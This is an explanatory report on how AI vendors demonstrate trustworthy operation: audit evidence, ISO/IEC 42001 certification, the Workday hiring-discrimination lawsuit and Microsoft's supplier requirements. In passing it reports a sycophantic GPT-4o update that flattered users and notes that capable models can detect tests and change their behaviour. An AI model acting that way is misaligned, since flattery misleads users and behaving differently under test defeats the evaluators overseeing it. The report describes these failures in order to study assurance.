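# How AI vendors demonstrate that they operate trustworthily

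## What an AI vendor has to show, and who checks it

An AI vendor is a company that sells a product built on an AI model, which it may have trained itself or rent from another company. Buyers can judge how well the product performs because vendors publish scores on standard tests and many offer a trial. It is much harder to find out how the vendor will run the product after the sale: what it does with customers' data, how it tests changes, who is responsible for a known risk, and whether it tells anyone when something breaks. Vendors offer certificates, auditors' reports and answers to long questionnaires as evidence on these points, and customers, insurers and governments have to decide how much of it to believe.

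ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, gives the standard definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The notes to the definition apply the term to organisations as well as products, and tie "verifiable" to measurement and objective evidence. A vendor that behaves impeccably but keeps no records therefore falls short, because outsiders cannot tell it apart from a careless one.

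The definition does not require the expectations to be reasonable, so a buyer who expects a chatbot never to make a mistake will find every vendor untrustworthy. A more useful concept is trustworthy operation, which means running an AI product so that it meets the justified expectations of those who rely on it, in a way that others can verify.

### What a test score leaves out

A score applies to one version of a product on the day of the test, and products change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes in unusual detail how such changes can make a product worse. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had complained for weeks that its quality was declining. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products, none of which altered the underlying model. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced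 a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

The API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models, was unaffected, so a buyer who tested the models there would have noticed nothing. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product. The instruction had gone through weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only later, when it ran a broader set. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes an earlier episode in which infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers and the early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback.

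Ability scores also don't measure how well a vendor protects data. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other software companies, disclosed its second security incident. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incident exposed customer data, including some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking product. Many of these Notion customers had probably never heard of Fireworks. A worse case involved CreditNirvana, an Indian company whose AI agents telephone debtors. Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, adds that two flaws also exposed about 315,000 call recordings, and that one of them could have let an attacker run the company's agents. The outside researcher who found the flaws said the company fixed them in a day,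 but they may have been there for years.

Sometimes a company knows about a risk but nobody has the job of acting on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed this risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems, but the release process contained no evaluation for it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because its formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI also did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

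These accounts are public largely because the companies chose to publish them. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, whereas aviation has long had one. They add that a vendor might prefer silence because documenting its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that discloses little avoids that risk. This diagnosis helps their case for a certification scheme, but the incentive is real, so a clean incident history may mean only that the vendor has not published its incidents.

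### From a claim to an auditor's finding

Tarn, a fictional company, sells a customer-service agent to electricity suppliers. The agent answers questions about bills, moves payment dates and grants small refunds. Tarn rents the underlying model from a large developer and adds its own instructions, tools and filters. Tarn claims on its website, "We test every model update before release."

A buyer can do little with that sentence on its own. It should be backed by a control, which is a rule, procedure or technical measure that keeps a named risk within bounds. Tarn's control is a release gate in its deployment software, which blocks each update until it has passed a fixed set of tests and a named manager has signed it off. The gate records the date, version and result of each test, and the manager's signature with the time. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*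 (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) calls for this kind of evidence, including version and change records, access controls and incident reporting, alongside benchmark results, which it considers incomplete on their own.

An auditor asks for a list of the year's updates, samples ten, and checks that each has a test log and a signature. Nine have both, but the tenth has only the log.

Financial auditors have long dealt with findings like this, and their rules apply well here. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of US listed companies. Under its *AS 2201*, which covers controls over financial reporting, a control can count as effective without working every time, but the auditor has to establish what each deviation means. A missing signature could mean that the manager approved an urgent fix by telephone and forgot to sign, or that any engineer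 can switch the gate off. In the second case, the nine signatures are weak evidence that the control works.

A sample of ten updates is also small. Suppose that Tarn releases updates often and that the auditor chose her ten at random. If one update in ten had gone out unsigned all year, there would still be about a 35% chance that her sample contained no unsigned updates. If she finds none, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 26%, at 95% confidence. If she finds one, the limit rises to 39%.

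Even those figures depend on how Tarn chose the updates. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on evidence, distinguishes sampling from selecting particular items, such as suspicious ones, and forbids auditors to project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. If Tarn had hand-picked the ten updates, her results would apply only to those ten. She also has to check that the list of updates is complete, because emergency fixes are the most likely to skip the gate and the easiest to leave off the list.

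Auditors assess a control's design and operation separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its purpose if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether they did so over the period in question. The missing signature is a lapse in operation. Tarn's more serious problem is one of design, because its gate applies only to a "model update". None of Anthropic's three changes altered the model, so such a gate would have let all of them through, and its records would have shown no lapse.

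OpenAI's sycophantic update was also a failure of design. The company ran its evaluations, expert testing and user trial, and weighed the results before deciding to launch. An auditor who had sampled that release would probably have found every step in place. But the process had no test for sycophancy and no rule that testers' doubts could stop a launch. OpenAI has since promised both. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. *Singapore's First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails* (Jungco, 2026) describes a cruder failure, in which a company put AI-generated code into service without adequate testing and more than 95,000 customer emails leaked.

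### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. If Tarn's own staff review the release gate, the assessment is first-party. If an electricity supplier sends people to review it before buying, the assessment is second-party, because the supplier has an interest as a user. A third-party assessment requires a body that is independent of Tarn and has no such interest. An assessment by a consultant who works on Tarn's behalf and under its control is still first-party, even if the report carries the consultant's name.

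Customers have good reason to check a vendor carefully, but they see only what the vendor agrees to show them, and each customer has to repeat the same work. A third party can do the work once for everybody. Self-assessment is cheap, and *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, says that a supplier's own declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties or recalls can deal with bad products. By that test, Tarn might declare for itself that its agent uses the right logo, but an outsider should check how the agent handles refunds and access to customers' accounts.

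Standards bodies and accountants use the word "attestation" differently. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it is any statement that someone has demonstrated that requirements are met. It is called a declaration if the vendor makes it and a certification if a third party does. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for a signed opinion on a company's claims about its controls. The best-known example among software companies is the SOC 2 report. A certificate therefore shows a buyer only that the requirements were met, while an attestation report contains the accountant's opinion and any reservations. Neither is a legal guarantee. ISO/IEC state that a statement of conformity does not by itself create contractual or legal guarantees.

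Every such document has a scope: the products, sites, controls and dates that the assessor looked at. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a safety standard for the cord doesn't help someone worried about the heating element. Tarn might hold a valid certificate that covers only last year's product, or only one office, and still put the badge on its home page. Certifiers often assess something other than a product, such as an AI management system. This is the set of policies, roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to govern its AI, as specified in ISO/IEC 42001. A company can run such a system well and still sell an agent that makes billing errors.

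Certifiers need checking too. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that Tarn doesn't control may still lack impartiality because it wants Tarn's fee again next year. The usual remedy is accreditation, in which a higher body formally recognises that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Accreditation bodies have their own standard to meet. As Carnahan and Phelps explain, these bodies attest to their own compliance, although assessors from peer bodies may also examine them. The hierarchy has to end somewhere, and it ends in this self-declaration, but a buyer is still better off with an accredited certifier than with one that nobody has examined.

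### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Financial auditors rank their methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily yield. From weakest to strongest, the methods are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control themselves. Under the PCAOB standard, asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Evidence also carries more weight when it comes from an independent source or when the auditor obtains it directly. Applied to what AI vendors usually offer, these principles give roughly the following order, from weakest to strongest.

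| Evidence | In Tarn's case | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A written rule that every update needs tests and a signature | What the company has committed itself to | Whether anyone follows the rule |
| Questionnaire answer | "Yes" beside "Do you test updates?" | That the vendor made the claim to this buyer, which matters if it proves false | Whether the claim is true |
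| Record | One test log and signature, which Tarn selected | That the gate ran at least once, if the record is genuine | How often it ran |
| Sampled record | Ten updates that an auditor drew from a complete list | Roughly how often the gate ran over the period | Whether the tests were any good; rare lapses |
| Independent test | Outsiders try to make the agent reveal another customer's bill | How one version behaved under those attacks | Later versions, other attacks, how the company works |
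| Continuous monitoring | Automatic checks on live conversations and on each release | How the product is behaving now | Anything that the checks do not measure |

The order is a rule of thumb. An independent test and a sampled record provide different information, and a buyer who has to entrust customer accounts to Tarn needs both. A policy is weak evidence of conduct, but the auditor needs one to compare the conduct with.

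The results of independent tests also depend heavily on the tester's choices. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows this with one risk, the leaking of personal data. The three authors work for Eticas, a firm that sells AI audits, and they took their numbers from a public benchmark of an early version of GPT-4. The benchmark measured how often the model repeated an email address that someone had put into the conversation. It did so in 0% of trials when shown no examples of such a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. A vendor that reported only the first test could have advertised a perfect score. Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and lets the worst result set the grade, which here was an E, the lowest. It calls its severity thresholds a first attempt and keeps most of its other thresholds private, so outsiders can check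 little of the method beyond this example. Its catalogue also lists leaks from one customer to another, which Tarn's buyers would worry about most, but Eticas had no test for them at the time of the paper.

A test is also less reliable when its subject can notice it. The PCAOB warns auditors that people may work differently when watched, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues raise the same concern about AI models, the most capable of which can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour. This is one reason to rank monitoring of real use as the strongest kind of evidence in the table. Monitoring worked reasonably well for OpenAI, which watched early usage and feedback for two days after releasing an update in April 2025 and began to withdraw it on the third. It worked less well for Anthropic, whose own evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems Claude Code's users were reporting.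 Both vendors were monitoring themselves. A dashboard full of green lights from Tarn would also be first-party evidence, so a buyer should ask who outside Tarn can see the alerts behind it.

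## Workday: a certified AI management system and a discrimination lawsuit

Workday sells software for hiring, paying and managing staff, and more than 11,000 organisations use it. In June 2025 Workday (2025) announced that two outside firms had checked its AI governance programme. Schellman, an audit firm, certified the programme to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, attested that the programme aligned with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. According to the announcement, this step "directly addresses any concerns" about how Workday identifies and reduces AI risks to human rights and safety.

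Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday in February 2023, claiming that its hiring tools discriminate. Twenty-seven days before the announcement, a federal judge in California let other applicants over 40 join the lawsuit. The case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is ongoing, and no court has found that the tools are biased. But the lawsuit is forcing Workday to defend its tools' results in public, which its certification did not require.

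### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the standard has the same structure as the older ones for quality management and information security, a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

Ostler, a fictional company, sells a tool that scores résumés from 0 to 100 against a job advertisement. Clause 4 covers the organisation's context, so Ostler first decides which products its management system will cover, whether it is a developer, provider or user of each, and who has a stake in them. Job applicants have a stake even though they never bought anything from Ostler. The company may include the résumé tool and leave out its interview-scheduling chatbot. However, Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who both work for Schellman, note in *AI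 Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that the certified scope names the AI systems in it. Under Clause 5, which covers leadership, senior managers adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what.

Ostler does most of its analysis under clause 6, on planning. In an impact assessment, it considers how the tool could affect individuals, groups and society. For example, a 58-year-old could miss out on an interview because the model has learned to favour recent graduates. ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard from 2025, gives guidance on these assessments. Ostler uses the results in a risk assessment, where it judges how likely and how serious each harm is. It then records the risks in a register and decides how to treat them.

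Ostler needs controls to treat the risks. Annex A of the standard lists 38 under nine objectives, on subjects such as data, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers. Ostler compares its own controls with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls that apply and justifies the choice. If it built everything itself, it might argue that a control on suppliers was irrelevant. Manimbo and Sigman expect nearly all the controls to apply to any organisation, though how far each applies depends on the organisation's role.

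Clause 7 deals with support, mainly money, competent staff and documents. Clause 8, on operation, requires Ostler to put its plans into practice and to repeat the risk and impact assessments when the tool changes significantly. Clause 9 requires Ostler to monitor and measure how the system is performing, to have an internal auditor look for departures from the standard and from Ostler's own rules, and to have senior managers review the results. Clause 10 covers improvement, which includes corrective action. If the internal auditor finds that nobody ran the March bias check, Ostler has to run it, find out why it was missed, and make sure that the fix works.

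The standard does not specify how equal a hiring tool's results must be. As Dhiman points out, it governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. This is hard to avoid in a standard that both law firms and makers of medical devices can use, but it means that Ostler sets many of the criteria it will later have to meet.

### How the certification audit works

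Tamura (2025), a manager at the certifier Schellman, describes the audit in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Stage 1 typically takes one or two days. The auditors read the scope, policies, assessment methods and statement of applicability to see whether the company has designed a system that meets the standard. They report any areas of concern, and the company usually has four to twelve weeks to deal with them before stage 2. If more than six months pass, it may have to repeat stage 1.

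In Stage 2, which lasts from three days to nine or more, the auditors test whether the system works in practice. They examine records and interview the people who run the controls. This initial audit covers every Annex A control in scope. A company can still be certified if the auditors find nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, the certifier issues the certificate once the company has properly corrected them.

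The certificate is valid for three years, subject to a surveillance audit each year. A surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit and often relies on samples. Tamura describes both kinds of audit as reading documents and holding meetings. Auditors can learn a lot that way about whether people follow a procedure, but they are much less likely to discover that a model is giving bad scores, because they don't normally run it on test résumés.

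In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Workday had announced its certificate the month before, so the standard came too late for the original audit, but certifiers already had to follow a general standard for auditing management systems. According to Manimbo and Sigman, Schellman was the first certifier that ANAB, a US accreditation body, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

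ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from selling their certification clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also cannot carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". A certifier may check whether a client is ready for the audit and point out opportunities for improvement, but it may not recommend specific solutions. These rules stop a certifier from assessing its own work, but they don't change the fact that the client pays the certifier's fee.

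Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year with AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. They must also have experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years. The team as a whole must understand bias, data quality and impact assessment. One year with AI is a modest requirement for someone who may have to judge whether a vendor's fairness test makes sense, although the certifier must also show that the team is competent in the client's field.

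The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Ostler could therefore announce that it runs a certified management system, but it could not label the résumé tool "certified".

Workday's announcement does not state the scope of its certificate. It refers to the company's AI governance programme without listing products, sites or the version of the statement of applicability. A buyer would need to see the certificate itself to know whether it covers the hiring tools in the lawsuit. It is also hard to tell how rare the credential is. Manimbo and Sigman report that interest in certification has surged but give no number, and no official count of certificates is readily available.

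### Why the NIST credential is an attestation

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Workday contributed technical expertise while NIST was writing the framework, and says that NIST's first case study of a company adopting it was about Workday.

If Ostler followed the framework, it would "govern" by setting policies and making particular people accountable for the tool. It would "map" the risks by finding out how employers use the scores and who could be harmed, since an employer that reads every application creates a different risk from one that opens only the top twenty. It would "measure" the risks by testing the tool, for instance by comparing scores across age groups and checking whether high scorers go on to do the job well. It would then "manage" the risks by deciding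 which to deal with first, changing or withdrawing the model if necessary, and monitoring the results. The work is meant to be continuous, so a complaint from an applicant might lead Ostler to revisit its original map of the risks.

Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST describes outcomes to work towards and lets each organisation decide how far to go. Dhiman notes that the framework has no certification. NIST has set no pass mark, so a certifier would have nothing definite to certify against. An outside firm can still compare a company's practices with the guidance and sign a statement that they align. The statement's value depends on what the firm examined and how strictly it judged.

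In its announcement, Workday calls both credentials "accreditations", although accreditation properly means checking the certifiers. It also quotes Mandy Pote of Coalfire, who said that Workday had explained the design of its AI programme and provided documents and evidence of its risk practices. That is more than a questionnaire would provide, but a customer cannot tell from it whether Coalfire tested a hiring tool.

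### What an auditor would find at Ostler

Suppose Ostler's risk register includes the risk that its tool will score applicants over 40 too low. The tool marks anyone above a certain score as "recommended". Each month an analyst compares the recommendation rates of older and younger applicants. If the older group's rate is less than 80% of the younger group's, she opens a ticket, and the product manager has 30 days to investigate. Ostler took the 80% threshold from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies have long used to spot possible discrimination in hiring.

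An auditor assessing this control would probably sample the following records.

| Record | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | It covers this tool, and Ostler updated it after the last major change |
| Risk register | The age risk has an owner, a treatment and a review date |
| Four of the year's twelve bias reports | The analyst ran the check on complete data and calculated the rates correctly |
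| Tickets | Every result below 80% led to an investigation and a decision |
| Model change log | Ostler repeated the bias check before releasing each new version |
| Internal audit report and minutes of the management review | Managers saw the results and followed up any problems |

One of the four reports covers 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 aged 40 or older. The tool recommended 300 of the younger applicants (30%) and 250 of the older ones (25%). The older group's rate is 83% of the younger group's, so the analyst did not open a ticket, and the auditor has no nonconformity to record.

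There may still be a problem. If the two groups had the same chance of a recommendation, a gap at least this wide would occur in only about one month in eighty. The results also differed between two of Ostler's customers. Half of each age group applied to a retailer, where the tool recommended 150 of the 500 applicants in each group. The other half applied to a bank, where it recommended 150 of the younger applicants and 100 of the older ones, so the older group's rate was 67% of the younger group's. Nobody noticed the difference at the bank because Ostler's check combines the results from all its customers.

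Ostler has probably not breached the standard. It identified the risk, chose a control, ran it every month and showed managers the results. Even if the analyst had found the gap at the bank, Ostler could have investigated, concluded that the scores reflected relevant skills, and had a manager formally accept the remaining risk. A breach would be something like skipping the check for several months or ignoring a ticket. A good auditor might question the decision to combine customers' data, but the standard doesn't specify how to do the calculation.

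An unequal result is not automatically unlawful either. US law generally lets employers defend a practice that disadvantages one group if they can justify it, for example by showing that it tests something the job requires. The bank's older applicants might have lacked a qualification the job required. Ostler would need better evidence to find out, and might not know applicants' ages, since résumés rarely state them.

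### What Mobley and the other plaintiffs claim

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening features and been rejected every time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which is hearing the case. Three other named plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and Faithlinh Rowe, have joined him. Together they allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

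Drawing on Reuters, Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some rejections allegedly arrived within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign of automated screening. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, and that the AI may therefore learn to reproduce past bias. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race even if the software never received that information directly.

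These allegations are a reason to examine the tools, but they don't establish bias. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made about 27 million offers. That is roughly 13 applications per offer, so most applications would fail whatever software the employers used. A quick rejection might also come from an employer's own filter, such as a question about work permits.

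Workday's *Trust by Design*, an account of its AI practices by its chief responsible AI officer, calls the claims false. It says that the tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. It also says that Workday did not design the tools to reject candidates automatically or to identify protected characteristics, and did not train them on those characteristics. It adds that there is no evidence that Workday's AI harms protected groups.

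The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter may want to reconsider. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024. Customers can switch the features on or off, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a rejection.

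### Whether a vendor can be liable

US employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday did not reject Mobley for a job at Workday. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he sued the company as an "agent" of the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to go forward. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* reports that she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Plausibility is the standard for letting a claim proceed, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that this delegation happened.

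The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, the theory that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using this theory in civil rights enforcement. The order applied to the agencies, and Mobley's private lawsuit continued.

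On 16 May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to pursue their age claim collectively. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she said the critical issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, and that evidence common to the whole group could settle it even though employers use its recommendations differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, stressed that the ruling applied "at least at this early stage". Workday kept the right to argue later that the applicants should not proceed as a group.

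Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed. *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the disparate-impact claims survived in March. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

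A ruling on 22 June 2026 could matter more to other vendors. Workday had argued that, under California's employment discrimination law, its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge rejected this argument and held that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in regulated activities on an employer's behalf. She also let the plaintiffs rely on the allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, even for applicants who live elsewhere. But she struck out a theory the plaintiffs had added without permission, that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the same tools on its own applicants.

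On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of them. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as at nearly 500 that had not.

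That last argument is serious, because a tool cannot have caused a rejection at a company that had switched it off. It would be stronger with actual rejection rates by age, since people who failed to get jobs will describe failures both at employers that used the tool and at those that didn't. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because, according to Workday, the data that the parties obtained in the case doesn't include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge has set a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027.

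### Who can see the bias tests

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the results. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand them over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a published AI fact sheet, but the judge held that mentioning the existence of the tests outside the litigation did not waive the privilege.

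Lawyers' accounts differ on whether the order protected the raw data. Houston Harbaugh, another law firm, describes the data, code and results as all protected, while PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the underlying historical data. The magistrate also refused to make Workday produce applicant records held by its customers, because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. She ordered Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it submits to federal agencies, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

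Workday says that nothing shows its tools cause harm, but its own test results are confidential, and its customers hold much of the data an outsider would need to check this. The results may be entirely reassuring, and companies have ordinary legal reasons to keep such tests private. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction. If vendors follow this advice, more of them will be able to advertise that they test for bias without disclosing the results.

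The same problem could affect a certification audit. Workday told the court that it restricted access to the tests, including the code and results, to people who needed them to give legal advice. Workday did not say in its announcements whether Schellman's auditors saw them. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a client must tell the certifier before the audit if it is withholding confidential information, and the certifier must then decide whether it can audit adequately without it. If not, the audit must wait until the client grants access. But an auditor could reasonably decide that a procedure, a schedule and proof that testing took place were enough to judge the management system, and the certificate would then be valid even though nobody outside the company and its lawyers had seen a result.

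### How much the certificate should reassure a buyer

Workday's supporters can make a good case for the certificate. The company volunteered for an outside audit of work that many vendors do not document. To meet the standard, Workday had to assess how its AI affects people, track the risks and correct mistakes, and the certifier is supposed to return each year. Workday also has an advisory board that reviews new AI capabilities, and the company's directors oversee its use of AI. If the tools turned out to be biased, these arrangements should help the company find the cause and fix it.

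The certificate is also useful commercially because some large customers, including Microsoft, ask certain suppliers for it. It does not by itself prove compliance with the EU's AI Act, and its legal value can change quickly. In February 2026, Manimbo and Sigman cited Colorado's AI Act as a notable example of a law that recognised the standard as a possible defence, but Colorado repealed and replaced that Act the same year.

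Critics can reply that job applicants care about results, which the certification process did not have to examine. Ostler's auditor found a complete set of records but missed the bank. Critics can also point to Workday's announcement, in which a Schellman executive called his firm Workday's "trusted partner" and said that Workday "continues to set the standard for responsible AI". He may well believe it, but it is odd for an examiner to praise a company in that company's own press release.

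The certificate is reasonable evidence that Workday had a working system for managing AI risks when the auditors visited, so the critics go too far if they treat it as worthless. But it is weak evidence about whether a particular feature treats older applicants fairly, and it would have been just as weak if Mobley had never sued.

An employer choosing a hiring tool should therefore ask for two sets of documents. The certificate and statement of applicability will show whether the management system covers the features it plans to use. To judge the results, the employer also needs a bias test of those features, with selection rates for each group and for similar employers. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary, although the required comparisons cover only sex, race and ethnicity,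 not age. The employer can also check the results more easily than Workday can, because it knows whom it interviewed and hired.

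## Microsoft's supplier programme: what a large customer demands

If a vendor refuses to show its bias tests, a small employer can do little except buy elsewhere, but a very large customer can make such evidence a condition of purchase. Microsoft sets such conditions through its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme (SSPA), which covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or that use AI systems, in their work for the company. According to the programme's home page, *SSPA*, new suppliers cannot start work until they have completed its compliance process.

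Suppliers must meet Microsoft's Data Protection Requirements. Version 12, from March 2026, contains 63 requirements in sections A to K. Most concern privacy and security, and the 13 in Section K concern AI.

### How a supplier gets approval

A supplier starts by filling in a data processing profile, which Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) describes. The supplier states what kind of data it will handle, where, and whether it decides how to use the data or only follows Microsoft's instructions. It also declares whether it provides online software or AI, hosts websites, uses subcontractors, or handles payment cards or health records. These answers determine which requirements apply and whether Microsoft will accept the supplier's own statement that it meets them.

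Suppliers choose their own profiles, but Microsoft's departments can only give a supplier work that matches its approvals. A supplier that declares it handles no personal data cannot take on a contract that involves any, so suppliers have a reason not to understate the risk. This safeguard works only if the Microsoft employee who places the order describes the work correctly.

Every year, each supplier must attest that it complies with the requirements for its profile within 90 days of receiving the request. The SSPA team cannot grant extensions. Suppliers that finish on time have green status. If a supplier misses the deadline, it turns red, and Microsoft cannot process new purchase orders for its work under the programme until it is green again. Microsoft's purchasing software checks that a supplier is green and has the right approvals before a project can go ahead. Microsoft can also turn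 a supplier red for withholding evidence or ignoring questions about an incident.

The attestation is enough for low-risk work. Microsoft also wants independent assurance if, for example, a supplier keeps highly confidential data on its own systems or processes personal data for Microsoft through subcontractors. The supplier can pay an assessor to check it against the requirements, or it can often submit certificates instead, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. Microsoft may also accept a SOC 2 report for the security section if the auditor noted no qualifications.

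Microsoft has a separate rule for AI suppliers, which it divides into "publishers", who develop or control an AI system they provide to Microsoft, and "deployers", who integrate, host or run one for Microsoft. Both need independent assurance on Section K, through either an assessment or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) required suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if their AI had a "sensitive use", such as credit scoring, university admissions or medical diagnosis. The 2026 guide no longer requires any supplier to hold one, although individual Microsoft departments can add their own conditions.

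### What Section K requires

Microsoft (2026) lists the evidence it expects for most of its requirements. Several requirements in Section K concern responsibility. The supplier needs a contract with Microsoft that contains AI terms, and it must assign responsibility for the system's compliance to a particular person or team in writing. Its agreements with its own AI suppliers must cover data handling, confidentiality, intellectual property, liability and incidents. In its work for Microsoft, it also may not use AI for any "prohibited practice", a term the requirements do not define.

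Other requirements deal with failure. The supplier's incident plan must include telling Microsoft about any fault that harms one of the system's intended uses. It must also state how long the supplier would need to roll the system back, switch off a feature or update a model. These times are useful because a buyer can test them, for example by asking a supplier that claims it can roll back within an hour to demonstrate it. The supplier must also log failures, hallucinations and misuse, and record what it did about them.

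Requirement 60, on performance, is the most demanding. For each intended use, the supplier must define an acceptable range of error, including false positives and false negatives, and provide evidence of the system's accuracy. It must also describe the system's limitations, explain how far its test results apply in other settings, and document its defences against known attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Microsoft lets the supplier decide how much error is acceptable, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. But the supplier must disclose its figures to the customer, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate need not include any.

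Some of the evidence Microsoft lists does not match the requirement. Suppliers must give insight into how their AI makes decisions, but the evidence listed for this is the same failure log that Microsoft lists for monitoring. A supplier could keep an excellent log without being able to explain how its AI makes decisions.

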